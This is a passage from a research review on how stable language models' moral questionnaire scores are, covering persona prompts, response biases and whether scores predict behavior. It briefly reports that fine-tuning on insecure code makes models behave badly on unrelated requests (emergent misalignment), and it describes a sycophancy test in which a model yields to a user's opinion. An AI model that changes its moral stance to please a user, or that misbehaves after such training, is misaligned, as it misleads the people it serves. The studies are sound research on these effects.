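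The versions are not all equivalent. One rewrite of that persona gives her "financial struggles", whereas in the original she puts off financial reviews. Only one of the five instructions explicitly tells the model to answer in a way that matches its description. Since changing the instructions had some of the largest effects, part of the apparent artifact may be models following them. Changing the option symbols is a cleaner test because replacing 1–5 with A–E leaves the question the same, and this also changed the answers.

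### What averaging can and cannot remove

Whether such variation ruins a moral profile depends on whether it averages out. The JCGM, the international committee that defines measurement terms, describes random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the part that stays the same.

Suppose the ratings of each item have a standard deviation of 0.3, as in PERSIST's largest models. With six items per MFQ foundation and ten runs of the questionnaire, a researcher has 60 ratings to average. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the score, or its typical distance from the long-run average, is

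0.3 / √(6 × 10) ≈ 0.04.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Nano differ by 1.53 points on authority, so a standard error of 0.04 would be negligible. That figure assumes the six items in a run have independent errors, but the same influence could affect several of them. If the items' errors correlate at 0.5, the standard error is 0.07, which is still small compared with the difference.

The ten runs must also vary whatever caused the error. PERSIST's 0.3 comes from different orders and wordings, and ten runs of one prompt at a temperature of zero would give the same answer ten times. Messing shows that the error from the choice of prompt shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. If that choice moves a whole foundation score by 0.3, the error is still 0.3 after a thousand runs of one prompt, but averaging over ten prompts reduces it to just below 0.1.

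A bias toward one end of the answer scale survives even this. Say that a model's long-run authority score would be 2.5 without any bias, and that a preference for high ratings adds 0.5 to each item. The average over n runs is then

2.5 + 0.5 + random error,

and only the last term shrinks as n grows. Ten runs give about 3.0 with a standard error of 0.04, and a thousand runs give about 3.0 with a standard error of 0.004. The extra runs make the researcher more confident of the wrong number.

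*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) found that every model tested favored the last answer option, though to different degrees. If a prompt lists the MFQ's ratings from 0 to 5, this bias raises all five foundation scores. Because its strength varies between models, it can also change which model scores higher on authority. A model with acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with any statement whatever its content, would also score too high on the half of the MFQ that consists of statements. Unlike the Big Five questionnaire, the MFQ doesn't offset this with items on which agreement lowers the score.

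Reversing the scale is the obvious remedy, and Jung and colleagues also tried reversed answer options. When Andersen and Dichas made 1 the highest rating instead of the lowest, two of their models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B, still passed the questionnaire's attention check, but their profiles moved much closer to those of 1,282 Norwegian respondents. Gemma 4's squared distance from the Norwegian average, adjusted for variation among Norwegians, fell from 5.42 to 2.80. Andersen and Dichas report the midpoint of the results from the two versions, which is correct only if the bias is equally strong in both directions.

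Some models show little preference among answers once order and label biases are removed. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave US census questions to 43 models and found that they favored options labeled "A". When the order of the options was randomized, the answers tended toward an even spread, as if the models were choosing at random. These models are old, but some small recent ones have a similar problem. Half of those that Andersen and Dichas tested failed the attention check, although their flat answers looked close to human on average. One that failed, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave most items the same middling rating, but it ranked the five foundations almost identically under four versions of the prompt's closing words, with an agreement of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stable ranking can therefore come from a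 model that isn't responding to the questions properly.

### Are models incapable of consistency?

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models "lack the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency". This goes well beyond their evidence. They collected ratings of questionnaire items and acknowledge that self-reports may not capture behavior, so the instability is first a reason to doubt the questionnaires. They also didn't compare architectures, and the larger models they tested gave more stable ratings than smaller ones of broadly the same design. They reasonably caution that larger models also give more extreme ratings, which leaves less room for variation, but this doesn't show that the architecture is at fault.

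One study contrasts models with people, who keep a fairly stable picture of themselves, but no human group answered the 250 shuffled questionnaires. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that people's moral judgments also change with the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question.

A better test is to look for a stable judgment underlying the varying answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with 20 moral dilemmas. Each dilemma is a choice between doing harm for the greater good and following a moral rule. Some prompts ask whether the model approves of an action and others whether it opposes it, so a consistent model that answers yes to one will answer no to the other. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias toward answering "no" and toward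 the option printed last, which produced a discrepancy of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1.

Huang describes the chance that a model endorses the harmful act as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where θ is the model's stance from −1 to 1, m is the pull of the format, and s is how gradually the answer changes as the stance does. The sign of m depends on whether the format favors the act. Take invented values of 0.4 for m and 0.2 for s. A model that leans slightly toward the act, with θ at 0.1, endorses it 92 percent of the time in one format and 18 percent in the other. With θ at 0.9, it endorses the act at least 92 percent of the time in both. The same bias reverses a close call and barely affects a firm one.

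Huang measured θ without a yes-or-no question by having the models rate each course of action in 24 forms, which differed in wording, the range of the scale and which end was high. Each rating came from a separate conversation. Stances typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between forms, while stances across the dilemmas covered the whole range from −1 to 1. Huang also let models state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it. These classifications correlated with the ratings at 0.87 for the median configuration.

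A model can have a severe format bias and still take a steady position on a particular dilemma. This is strong evidence that models aren't generally incapable of consistency, but it doesn't establish that they have a moral profile. The dilemmas are well known, the stories never changed, and steady verdicts on 18 or 20 cases don't show that a model gives authority the same weight in every situation.

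Huang also found that extended reasoning reduced the largest format biases, by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5. This is compatible with PERSIST, where reasoning made answers more variable. Reasoning may make a model's answers vary more around their average while moving that average closer to the model's real stance, in which case averaging more runs would help.

### Could the format change the character?

A defender of the simulator view can accept all these numbers and interpret them differently. On this view, a model infers who is answering from the text, including the format of the question. Lettered options suggest an exam and a numbered scale suggests a psychologist's survey, so the model might simulate a different sort of person for each. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, models' self-descriptions were more favorable when a prompt contained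 ten personality questions than when it contained one, perhaps because ten questions look more like an assessment. The differences between languages in *One Model, Many Morals* could be interpreted the same way.

Response bias and a change of character would have different effects. If a model favors the last option, reversing the scale reverses the shift. A character who respects authority would rate it highly whichever end of the scale came first, and would also defer to authority when giving advice later in the same conversation. To test this, researchers could put Schwager and colleagues' instructions and option symbols before a dilemma that the model answers in its own words. If the advice shifts along with the ratings, the format has probably changed the character, whereas a shift in the ratings alone is response bias.

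Huang's results favor response bias, at least for leading models without a persona prompt. Numerical ratings and free-text decisions are very different formats, and if each had elicited a different character, the models' stances should have differed more between them.

Qwen3-8B, a small model, had a 99 percent chance of passing Andersen and Dichas's attention check with the usual scale but only a 30 percent chance with the scale reversed. Any attentive character would pass both, so the model was probably following the position of the numbers and ignoring their labels. When the researchers told it to answer as an ordinary Norwegian taking part in a survey, it passed the reversed version 98 percent of the time. The persona prompt affected whether this model read the scale correctly, so a change in its scores under such a prompt need not mean a change in values.

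## How far do personas and conversations move the moral profile?

Rewording an item shouldn't change the rating that a respondent with stable views gives it, but asking the respondent to answer as someone else, as a persona prompt does, may well change it. A chat about chess or grammar includes no such request, so if ratings shift after one, the shift needs a different explanation.

### Fifteen models and a hundred personas

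Costa and colleagues measured how much persona prompts change MFQ scores. They used 100 short descriptions, mostly of ordinary people, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants and a Chinese retailer who sells on eBay. Each of their 15 models answered the 30 items ten times as each persona, at a temperature of 0.1, giving 30,000 ratings per model. The researchers told the models to give each rating before their reasoning.

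The design separates two kinds of variation. Let μ(p,q) be the mean of a model's ratings of question q as persona p, and σ(p,q) their standard deviation when the same prompt is repeated. Robustness is

R = 1 / (average of σ(p,q) over all personas and questions).

For susceptibility, let τ(q) be the standard deviation of the means μ(p,q) across the 100 personas. Then

S = average of τ(q) over the 30 questions.

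A model that always rates an authority item 4 when playing a soldier and 1 when playing a painter has high robustness and high susceptibility on that item. If it instead picked ratings from 1 to 4 at random in both roles, it would have low robustness and almost no susceptibility.

The table shows eight of the 15 models, including the highest and lowest on each measure. The third column is 1/R, the average spread of repeated ratings in scale points.

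| Model | Robustness | Spread within a persona | Susceptibility (spread between personas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.036 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.069 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.078 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.100 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.218 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.300 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.306 | 0.70 |

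If one rating in a set of ten differs from the other nine by one point, the set's standard deviation is 0.32, the smallest possible value above zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average standard deviation of 0.009 therefore means that at least 97% of its sets contained ten identical ratings. DeepSeek V3's average is about what it would be if every set had one rating that differed by a point.

Personas moved every model's ratings by well over half a point. The spread between personas is about 80 times the spread within one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more than twice the spread within one even for DeepSeek V3. Robustness (consistency within a persona) and susceptibility (change between personas) are almost unrelated across the 15 models, with a correlation of −0.03, so a model that repeats its answers exactly in one role is no less likely to change them in another.

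Robustness measures only how consistent a model's answers are when an identical prompt is repeated, not when the wording changes. It also depends on temperature and would be infinite for every model at temperature zero. Costa and colleagues could compute results at other temperatures for the five GPT models, and the models' ranking by robustness stayed the same.

Three personas, chosen for their large effects, show how a persona can change a whole moral profile. They are a traditionalist who insists that people should celebrate Christmas only in December, a hardcore supporter of the Turkish football club Galatasaray, and a statistician wary of misinterpreting results. The scores are averages over the models.

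| Persona | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Christmas traditionalist | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| Galatasaray supporter | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Skeptical statistician | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

Giving the models a traditionalist persona, through an opinion about Christmas, raised their average authority score by 2.03 points. That is more than the 1.60-point gap between the highest and lowest of the 15 models on authority without a persona. This persona also puts authority first and fairness last, so ipsative stability (keeping one's own order of values) fails badly. The statistician persona lowers every score but keeps the default order.

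Care scores hardly changed for the traditionalist or the football supporter. Across all 100 personas, the models' susceptibility averages 0.55 for fairness and 0.63 for care, compared with 0.86 for authority, 0.89 for loyalty and 0.98 for purity. The models' default scores for care and fairness are already above 4 on a scale that ends at 5, which leaves little room for a persona to raise them. This may explain the lower susceptibility, or the scores for these two foundations may be more stable.

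Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most robust model when playing personas, but its default profile is odd. Without a persona, it scored 2.00 on care, the lowest of any model, with a standard error of zero. Its fairness score of 3.00 has a standard error of 1.00, which is exactly what two usable ratings of 2 and 4 would give. It may have declined to rate most of the items as itself, although it readily rated them as a tour guide.

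### Does pre-training fix susceptibility?

Model family accounts for 96 percent of the variance in robustness on a logarithmic scale, and size has no systematic effect. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, which differs between developers. Susceptibility varies much less and shows no statistically significant difference between families. They therefore attribute it mainly to pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, because developers use similar data and the same objective at that stage.

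The study didn't manipulate either stage of training, and models from one developer share much more than their post-training, including their training data and the software that serves them. The argument about susceptibility is weaker still. Model family accounts for 54 percent of the variance in susceptibility. Randomly grouping 15 models into six families would account for about 36 percent on average, but a sample this small could easily miss a real difference between families. All the models also played the same 100 people, so the similar spreads could partly reflect how different those people are.

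In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) further trained copies of four finished chat models on computer code with security flaws. Earlier research had found that such training makes models behave badly on unrelated requests. They trained other copies on secure code as a control. All the models then answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) as the same 100 personas.

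Further training can change a model's susceptibility a great deal, whatever sets its usual level. Training on insecure code raised susceptibility by 70 percent on average, and by at least 37 percent in every model. Gentler training runs on harmful medical, financial and sports advice raised it by only 4 to 16 percent. Training on insecure code also reduced robustness by 75 percent, but training on secure code reduced it by 60 percent, so most of that loss doesn't depend on harmful examples.

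A model's susceptibility score can rise without the model getting better at distinguishing between people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave a rating of 0 or 5 in 73 percent of its answers, up from 19 percent. Personas whose ratings had differed by a point or two were now at opposite ends of the scale. Costa and Vicente interpret this as damage to the model's ability to portray people with nuance.

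### Values that survive hundreds of personas

An earlier study, Lee, Lee and Cho's *When Prompting Fails to Sway* (2024), seems to contradict Costa and colleagues. Lee and colleagues gave seven models the MFQ and a questionnaire on personal values, and found that the models kept favoring the same answers whatever persona they played. The researchers call this inertia. On average, about 60 percent of a model's answers to an item were the same option, and for some items the figure exceeded 95 percent.

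Lee and colleagues drew three separate sets of 200 personas, with age, sex, country, religion, occupation and other attributes chosen at random. One persona was a 43-year-old Black Protestant, born in Romania and living in Uruguay, who had left education in early childhood but had an income of 9 out of 10. A model's answers correlated at around 0.99 across the three sets, which the researchers took as strong evidence that the preferences are deeply rooted in the model.

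The correlation can't support that conclusion, because it compares averages over 200 personas. Suppose personas move each answer by a standard deviation of one full point, about as much as in Costa and colleagues' most susceptible model. An average over 200 of them has a standard error of only 1/√200, or 0.07. If the averages for different items have a standard deviation of 0.8, then two sets of personas should correlate at about

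0.8² / (0.8² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.99.

Large individual shifts cancel out in the average, which also explains the finding that a model's average scores become more stable as the number of personas grows.

The figure of 60 percent is also compatible with Costa and colleagues' results, which emphasize the spread of answers rather than the majority who agree. If 60 percent of personas choose 4, 20 percent choose 3 and 20 percent choose 5, the standard deviation is 0.63, close to the susceptibility of the steadier models.

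Some inertia remains after this correction. More than 90 percent of the answers from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o strongly endorsed the statement that hurting a defenseless animal is among the worst things a person can do, while about half strongly endorsed teaching all children to respect authority. This matches the smaller shifts in care and fairness under Costa and colleagues' personas. But most people everywhere may condemn cruelty to animals, so a model that portrayed 200 strangers perfectly might give similar answers. Without ratings from 200 real people with those attributes, we can't tell whether the answers reflect the model's own values or accurate predictions of what such people would say.

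In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, and had them judge 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. The persona's political ideology explained surprisingly little of the variance in these judgments, at most 0.5 percent. Even that may be noise, because in a group of 1,144, an attribute with five categories would explain about 0.35 percent by chance.

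Models can fail to reflect a persona's politics in different ways. Qwen3-4B gave nearly every persona the same verdict. On average it used the equivalent of 1.2 of the five options, which is what happens if nine in ten personas choose the same one. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, used the equivalent of 4.3 options, but this variation was almost unrelated to the persona's politics. A wide spread of answers therefore doesn't show that a model is responding to the persona's politics.

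These models could follow some instructions. When persona descriptions assigned a high or low level of a personality trait, Qwen3-32B's scores on a personality questionnaire differed between the two groups by 13.7 standard deviations. Psychologists call a difference of 2 huge. So a description that names the trait being measured produces exaggerated differences, while a political label among 25 other attributes barely changes moral verdicts. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the moral scenarios, though, and people's politics may not affect their verdicts on those cases much either. They also tested mostly open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and none of the leading proprietary ones.

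*Political Bias in LLMs* (Münker, 2025) gave open models political personas and tested them on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). Their answers varied a lot between repetitions and only weakly matched those of real people with the same politics, and conservative personas matched least. A persona prompt can therefore change a model's moral profile without making it match the people the persona represents.

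### Small talk

The experiments so far all asked the model to adopt a persona. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 without one. They gave it questionnaires on personal and cultural values after short conversations on everyday topics, such as a game of chess or a request for a joke. In other versions, they put the questions inside computer code or after a Wikipedia paragraph about a musical genre. They repeated each test with 50 random orders of the answer options.

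Kovač and colleagues found that the topic of conversation and the text format each significantly changed scores on all ten personal values and all six cultural values. Paragraphs about music changed 13 of the 16. A chat about jokes raised the score for indulgence relative to a chat about grammar, and questions written as C++ code lowered the score for benevolence relative to ordinary chat. They concluded that it is a mistake to treat a language model as an individual with values of its own.

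The results for code may be response bias, but the results for conversations are harder to dismiss. With 50 repetitions, a statistical test can detect even small changes, but the shifts after conversations were often larger than those psychologists find in people over eight years of early adulthood.

The team's second study, *Stick to your Role!*, tested whether values keep their order in 21 models. Each model first exchanged a few messages with a copy of itself playing a human user, then answered a 40-item questionnaire on ten personal values, such as benevolence, tradition and power. The model played 60 characters from Tolkien's novels or 50 real people in one part of the study, and had no persona in the other.

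Without a persona, the most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had an ipsative stability of 0.84 across topics. Moving one of ten values five places in the ranking, with the others kept in sequence, gives a similar correlation of 0.82. Qwen-72B reached 0.73 and the chat version of Llama 2 70B only 0.47. Kovač and colleagues cite 0.59 for people from age 20 to 28, but eight years of adult life should change a person's values more than a new conversation topic would.

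With personas, Mixtral again had the highest rank-order stability, at 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. The figure for actual people between the ages of 20 and 28 is 0.66. These numbers measure how consistently the characters played by one model rank against each other, so they don't show that models lack stable values. With a correlation of 0.43, if Gandalf scores above another character on benevolence after a chat about grammar, he often doesn't after a chat about chess. The correlation doesn't measure whether Mixtral as a whole scores above Qwen in both conversations.

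A model can have a very strong trait and still show low rank-order stability among characters. If a model ignored the persona and rated benevolence the same way for all 60 characters, apart from a little random error, the error alone would determine the characters' order. That order would change with every topic, so the correlation would be close to zero even though the model's own values had not changed.

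Something similar seems to happen in longer conversations. As the exchange grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability among the characters fell from 0.42 to 0.16, while each character's own ordering of values remained stable. The characters were drifting toward a similar profile. Kovač and colleagues suspect that training models as assistants causes this drift. If the shared profile is the Assistant's, the result is evidence that the model returns to a default character, not that it lacks one.

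The study also had the characters choose how many of ten coins to give a beggar. Mixtral's rank-order stability across topics on this task was 0.31. In the most stable models, characters with higher benevolence scores gave more, but the correlation was below 0.3. When the characters found a lost bag and could steal or return it, no model scored above 0.16.

These models are old, and their results may not hold for current ones. The Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard* applies the method to more recent models, but it also compares simulated personas with one another, so a better score would show only that a model keeps those personas distinct. PERSIST gives some reason to expect steadier values today, since its larger models became more consistent when their earlier answers stayed in the conversation. But a list of earlier questionnaire answers encourages consistency much more strongly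 than a conversation about an unrelated topic such as chess.

*PTCBENCH* tested somewhat newer models, measuring personality rather than morality, and reports large shifts. Its 12 contexts include being in a bar, getting married and losing a job. In the divorce context, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14 points, although a summary table in the paper shows a smaller average change for Claude after divorce than after any other event.

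The size of these shifts is less alarming given the prompt, which described the event as happening to the model and added "Immerse yourself fully in this situation". The prompt also included a statement that the place and the event might influence the model's reactions. A model that answered exactly as before would have been ignoring its instructions. The benchmark therefore belongs with the persona experiments, and its results are weak evidence of how an ordinary conversation affects a model.

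### The actor's defense

Suppose an actor fills in the MFQ as herself and is then asked to answer as Iago, the villain of *Othello*. Her care score drops from 4.5 to 0.5. The second set of answers describes Iago, so the drop doesn't show that she lacks moral character. It measures how different she thinks he is from her. An actor who has firm values and understands the play well should produce a large difference.

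The same reasoning applies to persona prompts. Costa and colleagues told each model that it was "roleplaying", so they were asking for its ratings to change. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its high robustness and middling susceptibility, seems to have a precise idea of how each persona would answer. Costa and colleagues similarly conjecture that Anthropic's method of having models critique their own answers against written principles taught Claude to represent other people's moral reasoning more precisely. A model with no susceptibility would be bad at role-playing, and we would learn no more about its principles.

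This defense removes an objection to the trait view but isn't evidence for it. We know the actor has a character of her own because we can meet her after the show. The closest equivalent for a chat model is its behavior without a persona prompt, which on the simulator view is another role. Anyone using the defense must separately show that the model's default answers are stable and help predict what it does.

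The comparison with an actor also fails when the role includes real actions. An actor who plays a murderer uses a blunt knife, but a model that plays a swindler and emails fraudulent messages to real people has actually committed fraud, and being asked to perform is a poor excuse. A decent actor would refuse, so the model's response to such a persona prompt would be evidence about its dispositions. Costa and colleagues' personas can't test for such refusals, because almost all of them are harmless people and their only task is to rate statements.

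Small talk doesn't assign the model a role, so role-play doesn't explain shifts that follow it. If a person ranked benevolence above tradition after a joke, then reversed the order after discussing chess with a stranger, we would begin to doubt that her rankings expressed a settled view. Defenders of the trait view can reply that people's answers also respond to what came just before. That reply is reasonable for small changes, but less convincing when a few messages change a model's rankings more than years of adult life change a person's.

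A better reply is that a low correlation between topics can come from an unreliable test. If a model's value orderings correlate at only 0.5 between two conversations on the same topic, then a correlation of 0.5 between different topics is no evidence that the topic matters. Researchers should report both correlations. Unreliability doesn't explain the GPT-3.5 result, because the 2023 study compared differences between topics with the variation within each topic and found that the topic mattered. It may still explain the results for the less stable models in the 2024 study.

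### What the views can absorb

Large shifts under persona prompts are compatible with the **trait view** as long as the models keep their order relative to one another. Researchers could check this now, because Costa and colleagues have published every model's ratings for every persona. They could rank the 15 models on authority as the tour guide, rank them again as the eBay retailer, and see how well the rankings agree. High agreement would support lasting differences between models, although it could also arise because some models tend to give high ratings in general. Low agreement would be much stronger evidence against the trait view than any figure for susceptibility. There is already some evidence against it for GPT-3.5, whose values changed order after small talk, but hardly any for Mixtral, whose default ordering of values mostly survived.

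The **persona view** predicts both the large shifts and the return of a common profile in long conversations. It also fits one of Kovač and colleagues' comparisons, in which every model with further training for instructions or chat had higher ipsative stability without a persona than its base version, but the training did not consistently improve stability when models played characters. The view can't easily explain a change in values while the Assistant is still speaking. Its defenders could say that the chat about jokes had brought in a different character, but they would need evidence of this other than the changed scores.

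The **simulator view** easily explains why a model's moral profile moves, but not why it sometimes stays put. A sentence about Christmas makes a whole traditional outlook more likely, and the model fills in the rest. Yet a good predictor of people should also respond to whether someone is a conservative or a socialist. If human judgments of Xiao and colleagues' scenarios turn out to depend on politics, the view will have to explain why the models' judgments don't, and why Tolkien's characters tend to converge. We would expect neither from a system that simply becomes whoever the text describes.

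The **conversation view** treats each conversation as a different respondent, so it is compatible with every shift reported here. Agreement between conversations is harder to explain on this view. Each of Claude Sonnet 4.5's sets of ten identical ratings came from ten separate conversations. If those were ten different respondents, something they shared made them answer alike, and the obvious candidates are the trained weights and the description of the persona.

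## Do moral questionnaire scores predict what models do?

A chat model's default moral profile can be fairly stable even though persona prompts change it a lot. For anyone choosing a model, that stability matters only if the scores predict what the model will do. Testing this requires several cases in which both scores and behavior vary, which can be different models, repeated runs of one model, or different questions put to one model. Scores might predict behavior in one of these comparisons but not in the others. For example, they might show which of two models is more deferential without showing when either will defer.

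### Comparing the MFQ with advice

Jung and colleagues describe early work, from 2024, that compared the MFQ answers of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 with their answers to short moral vignettes and found reasonable validity but low reliability. However, the vignettes had fixed answer options, which made them more like a second questionnaire than like the conversations in which people use chat models.

Jung and colleagues ran a more direct test by comparing MFQ scores with advice that models wrote in their own words. They presented the study in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. The researchers gave 17 models the MFQ at each model's default temperature and repeated it five times with different random seeds. They did the same with a 22-item test of sexism and an eight-item test of racism.

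The researchers first checked whether small changes to the prompt changed the answers. GPT-5 drafted a new wording for each item, and the researchers corrected the drafts. Across the 13 models with listed figures, an average of 64 percent of MFQ answers stayed the same after rewording. Reversing the order of the answer options left 58 percent unchanged, ranging from 40 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 72 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon left 90 percent unchanged.

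Although the two averages are close, Jung and colleagues call the first result acceptable and the second poor, mostly because they apply different standards. For rewording, they compared the models with 144 Americans who answered both versions, and most models fell within the normal human range. For reversal, they expected nearly every answer to stay the same, because earlier research found that reversal has little effect on people. The two results differ more on the sexism test, where Qwen 2.5 7B kept 55 percent of its answers after rewording and 19 percent after reversal.

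The measure is also strict because it counts a move from 4 to 5 as a changed answer, just like a move from 0 to 5. A foundation score that averages six ratings can therefore stay almost the same while several of those ratings change.

### The tests agree with each other

Jung and colleagues also checked whether scores on related tests correlate as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (rank correlation 0.47). Authority scores rose with benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43), and fairness scores fell as hostile sexism rose (−0.37). All three correlations were in the direction they expected from studies of people.

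These figures are imprecise because they come from only 17 models, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.47 runs from about zero to 0.78. A tendency to agree with any statement could also produce some of the link between authority and benevolent sexism, because agreeing raises the score on most items in both scales. That tendency would not explain the fairness result as easily, since a model that agreed with everything would tend to score high on both fairness and hostile sexism. The answers therefore seem to have some structure beyond response bias.

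Many validation studies stop at this kind of evidence. If Jung and colleagues had done the same, they could have reported that the tests work moderately well on language models.

### The tests disagree with behavior

To measure behavior, Jung and colleagues asked the models for advice on moral dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. Each dilemma came with a possible action, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the advice favored that action, opposed it or was ambiguous. A model's advice score for authority is the share of authority dilemmas in which it recommended an action that respects authority or advised against one that defies it. The other four scores work the same way.

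The table shows the scores of 12 models, all with downloadable weights. It lists one authority score as 0.26, although the paper prints it as .026.

| Foundation | Source of the dilemmas | Lowest advice score | Average | Highest advice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | DailyDilemmas, a research dataset | 0.44 (Gemma 3 1B) | 0.56 | 0.64 (Qwen 3 4B) |
| Fairness | DailyDilemmas | 0.59 (Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B) | 0.65 | 0.71 (Gemma 3 4B) |
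| Loyalty | DailyDilemmas | 0.32 (Qwen 2.5 32B) | 0.36 | 0.45 (Qwen 3 4B) |
| Authority | Reddit advice forums | 0.23 (Gemma 3 1B) | 0.27 | 0.34 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Purity | Reddit advice forums | 0.39 (Gemma 3 1B) | 0.51 | 0.57 (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Jung and colleagues compared the models' ranking on each test with their ranking on the matching task. They left out Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, because it did not follow the task instructions well enough. Across the remaining 16 models, they reported negative or weakly positive correlations. Using the MFQ to pick the model most likely to give purity-minded advice would have worked little or no better than choosing at random.

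The averages are weak evidence that the scores predict advice, because each foundation has its own dilemmas and the levels aren't comparable. These models did favor fairness and care in their advice more than loyalty and authority, and the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested also scored highest on fairness and care. But if the Reddit users who wrote about authority mostly had unreasonable bosses, a sensible adviser would score low on authority whatever its general view of obedience.

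Scores on the sexism and racism tests had weak to strong negative correlations with behavior, so models that scored as less biased tended to behave in more biased ways. To measure sexist behavior, Jung and colleagues had each model write 48 reference letters, half for a woman named Kelly and half for a man named Joseph, with matching ages and occupations. They then counted words that hiring research associates with gender stereotypes. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism test, yet it filled the women's letters with words about warmth and generosity.

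To measure racism in models' recommendations, researchers wrote pairs of prompts from imaginary users who differed only in race and asked which neighborhood of a large American city to move to. The models chose from 20 neighborhoods, and the disparity score measures how much better off the neighborhoods they recommended to white users were. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show a larger disparity in their recommendations. Gemma 3's disparity score was 0.01 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 2.56 for the 12-billion-parameter version.

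The smallest Gemma model may seem fairer than the larger ones only because it has learned too little about Chicago's neighborhoods to sort people into them by race. Its racism score is also hard to interpret, because it changed every answer when the researchers reversed the options. Larger models have probably learned more about cities and about which answers are socially acceptable, and that alone could produce a negative correlation between test scores and behavior.

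In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar split in tests of bias. They found that models can pass tests that ask openly about social bias and still show implicit biases, much as people with egalitarian beliefs do.

### How much can 16 models show?

Jung and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's rank on the test and its rank on the task, and n is the number of models, then

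r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

With 16 models, a single model can change the correlation a lot. Suppose the two rankings are identical except that the model ranked first on the test comes last on the task. Its squared rank difference (d²) is 225. The other 15 models each move up one place and add 1, so the sum is 240 and the correlation falls from 1 to 0.65.

The study is good evidence against a strong relationship between MFQ scores and advice, but it can't rule out a modest one. If the true correlation between authority scores and authority advice were 0.3, a sample of 16 independent models would still show a negative correlation about one time in seven. The study's models also aren't independent, since four developers built all of them and Google built six.

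The models' advice was also quite similar. Their authority scores, for example, differ by at most 0.11, so small scoring errors could change the order. When two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments, they agreed with 88. The disagreements usually involved long answers, so GPT-4o may have misread wordy models' answers more often. If it misread 12 percent of one model's answers and every mistake went in the same direction, that model's score would be off by 0.12, enough to move it from one end of the authority ranking to the other. Real mistakes would partly cancel out but still tend to weaken any correlation.

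Hedging can distort the scores as well. Counting ambiguous advice in the total lowers a model's score on all five foundations. Gemma 3 1B has the lowest score on three of them and nearly the lowest on the other two. The more likely reason is that its advice is unclear, though it could also give less weight than other models to almost every moral concern.

Finally, Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one task for each test. The MFQ's authority items concern children's respect for authority, the roles of men and women, and a soldier's duty to obey. A model could consistently endorse all of these items and still tell an employee to stand up to a manager.

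### Personality scores and a card game

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of behavior but measured personality instead of moral values. They gave models the 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire on self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. They ran every test 27 times per model, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

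Han and colleagues compared six base models with their instruction-trained versions and found that post-training made the self-reports steadier. Scores varied about 40 percent less on the Big Five and 45 percent less on self-regulation. The trained models also scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Their scores correlated more as people's do, with higher self-regulation accompanying higher conscientiousness and lower neuroticism, so by the usual checks they seemed to have something like a personality.

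The researchers then tested 12 instruction-trained models on tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, weighing the rewards from good cards against the penalties from bad ones. Another task measured whether the model associated racial and other social groups with good or bad words. In a third, the model answered factual questions, and the researchers compared its initial confidence with its accuracy and with its confidence when it reviewed the answer.

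The last task was the closest to morality. It measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. The model first judged a moral dilemma on its own. Han and colleagues then presented the same dilemma after a user had expressed the opposite opinion, and recorded whether the model changed its answer.

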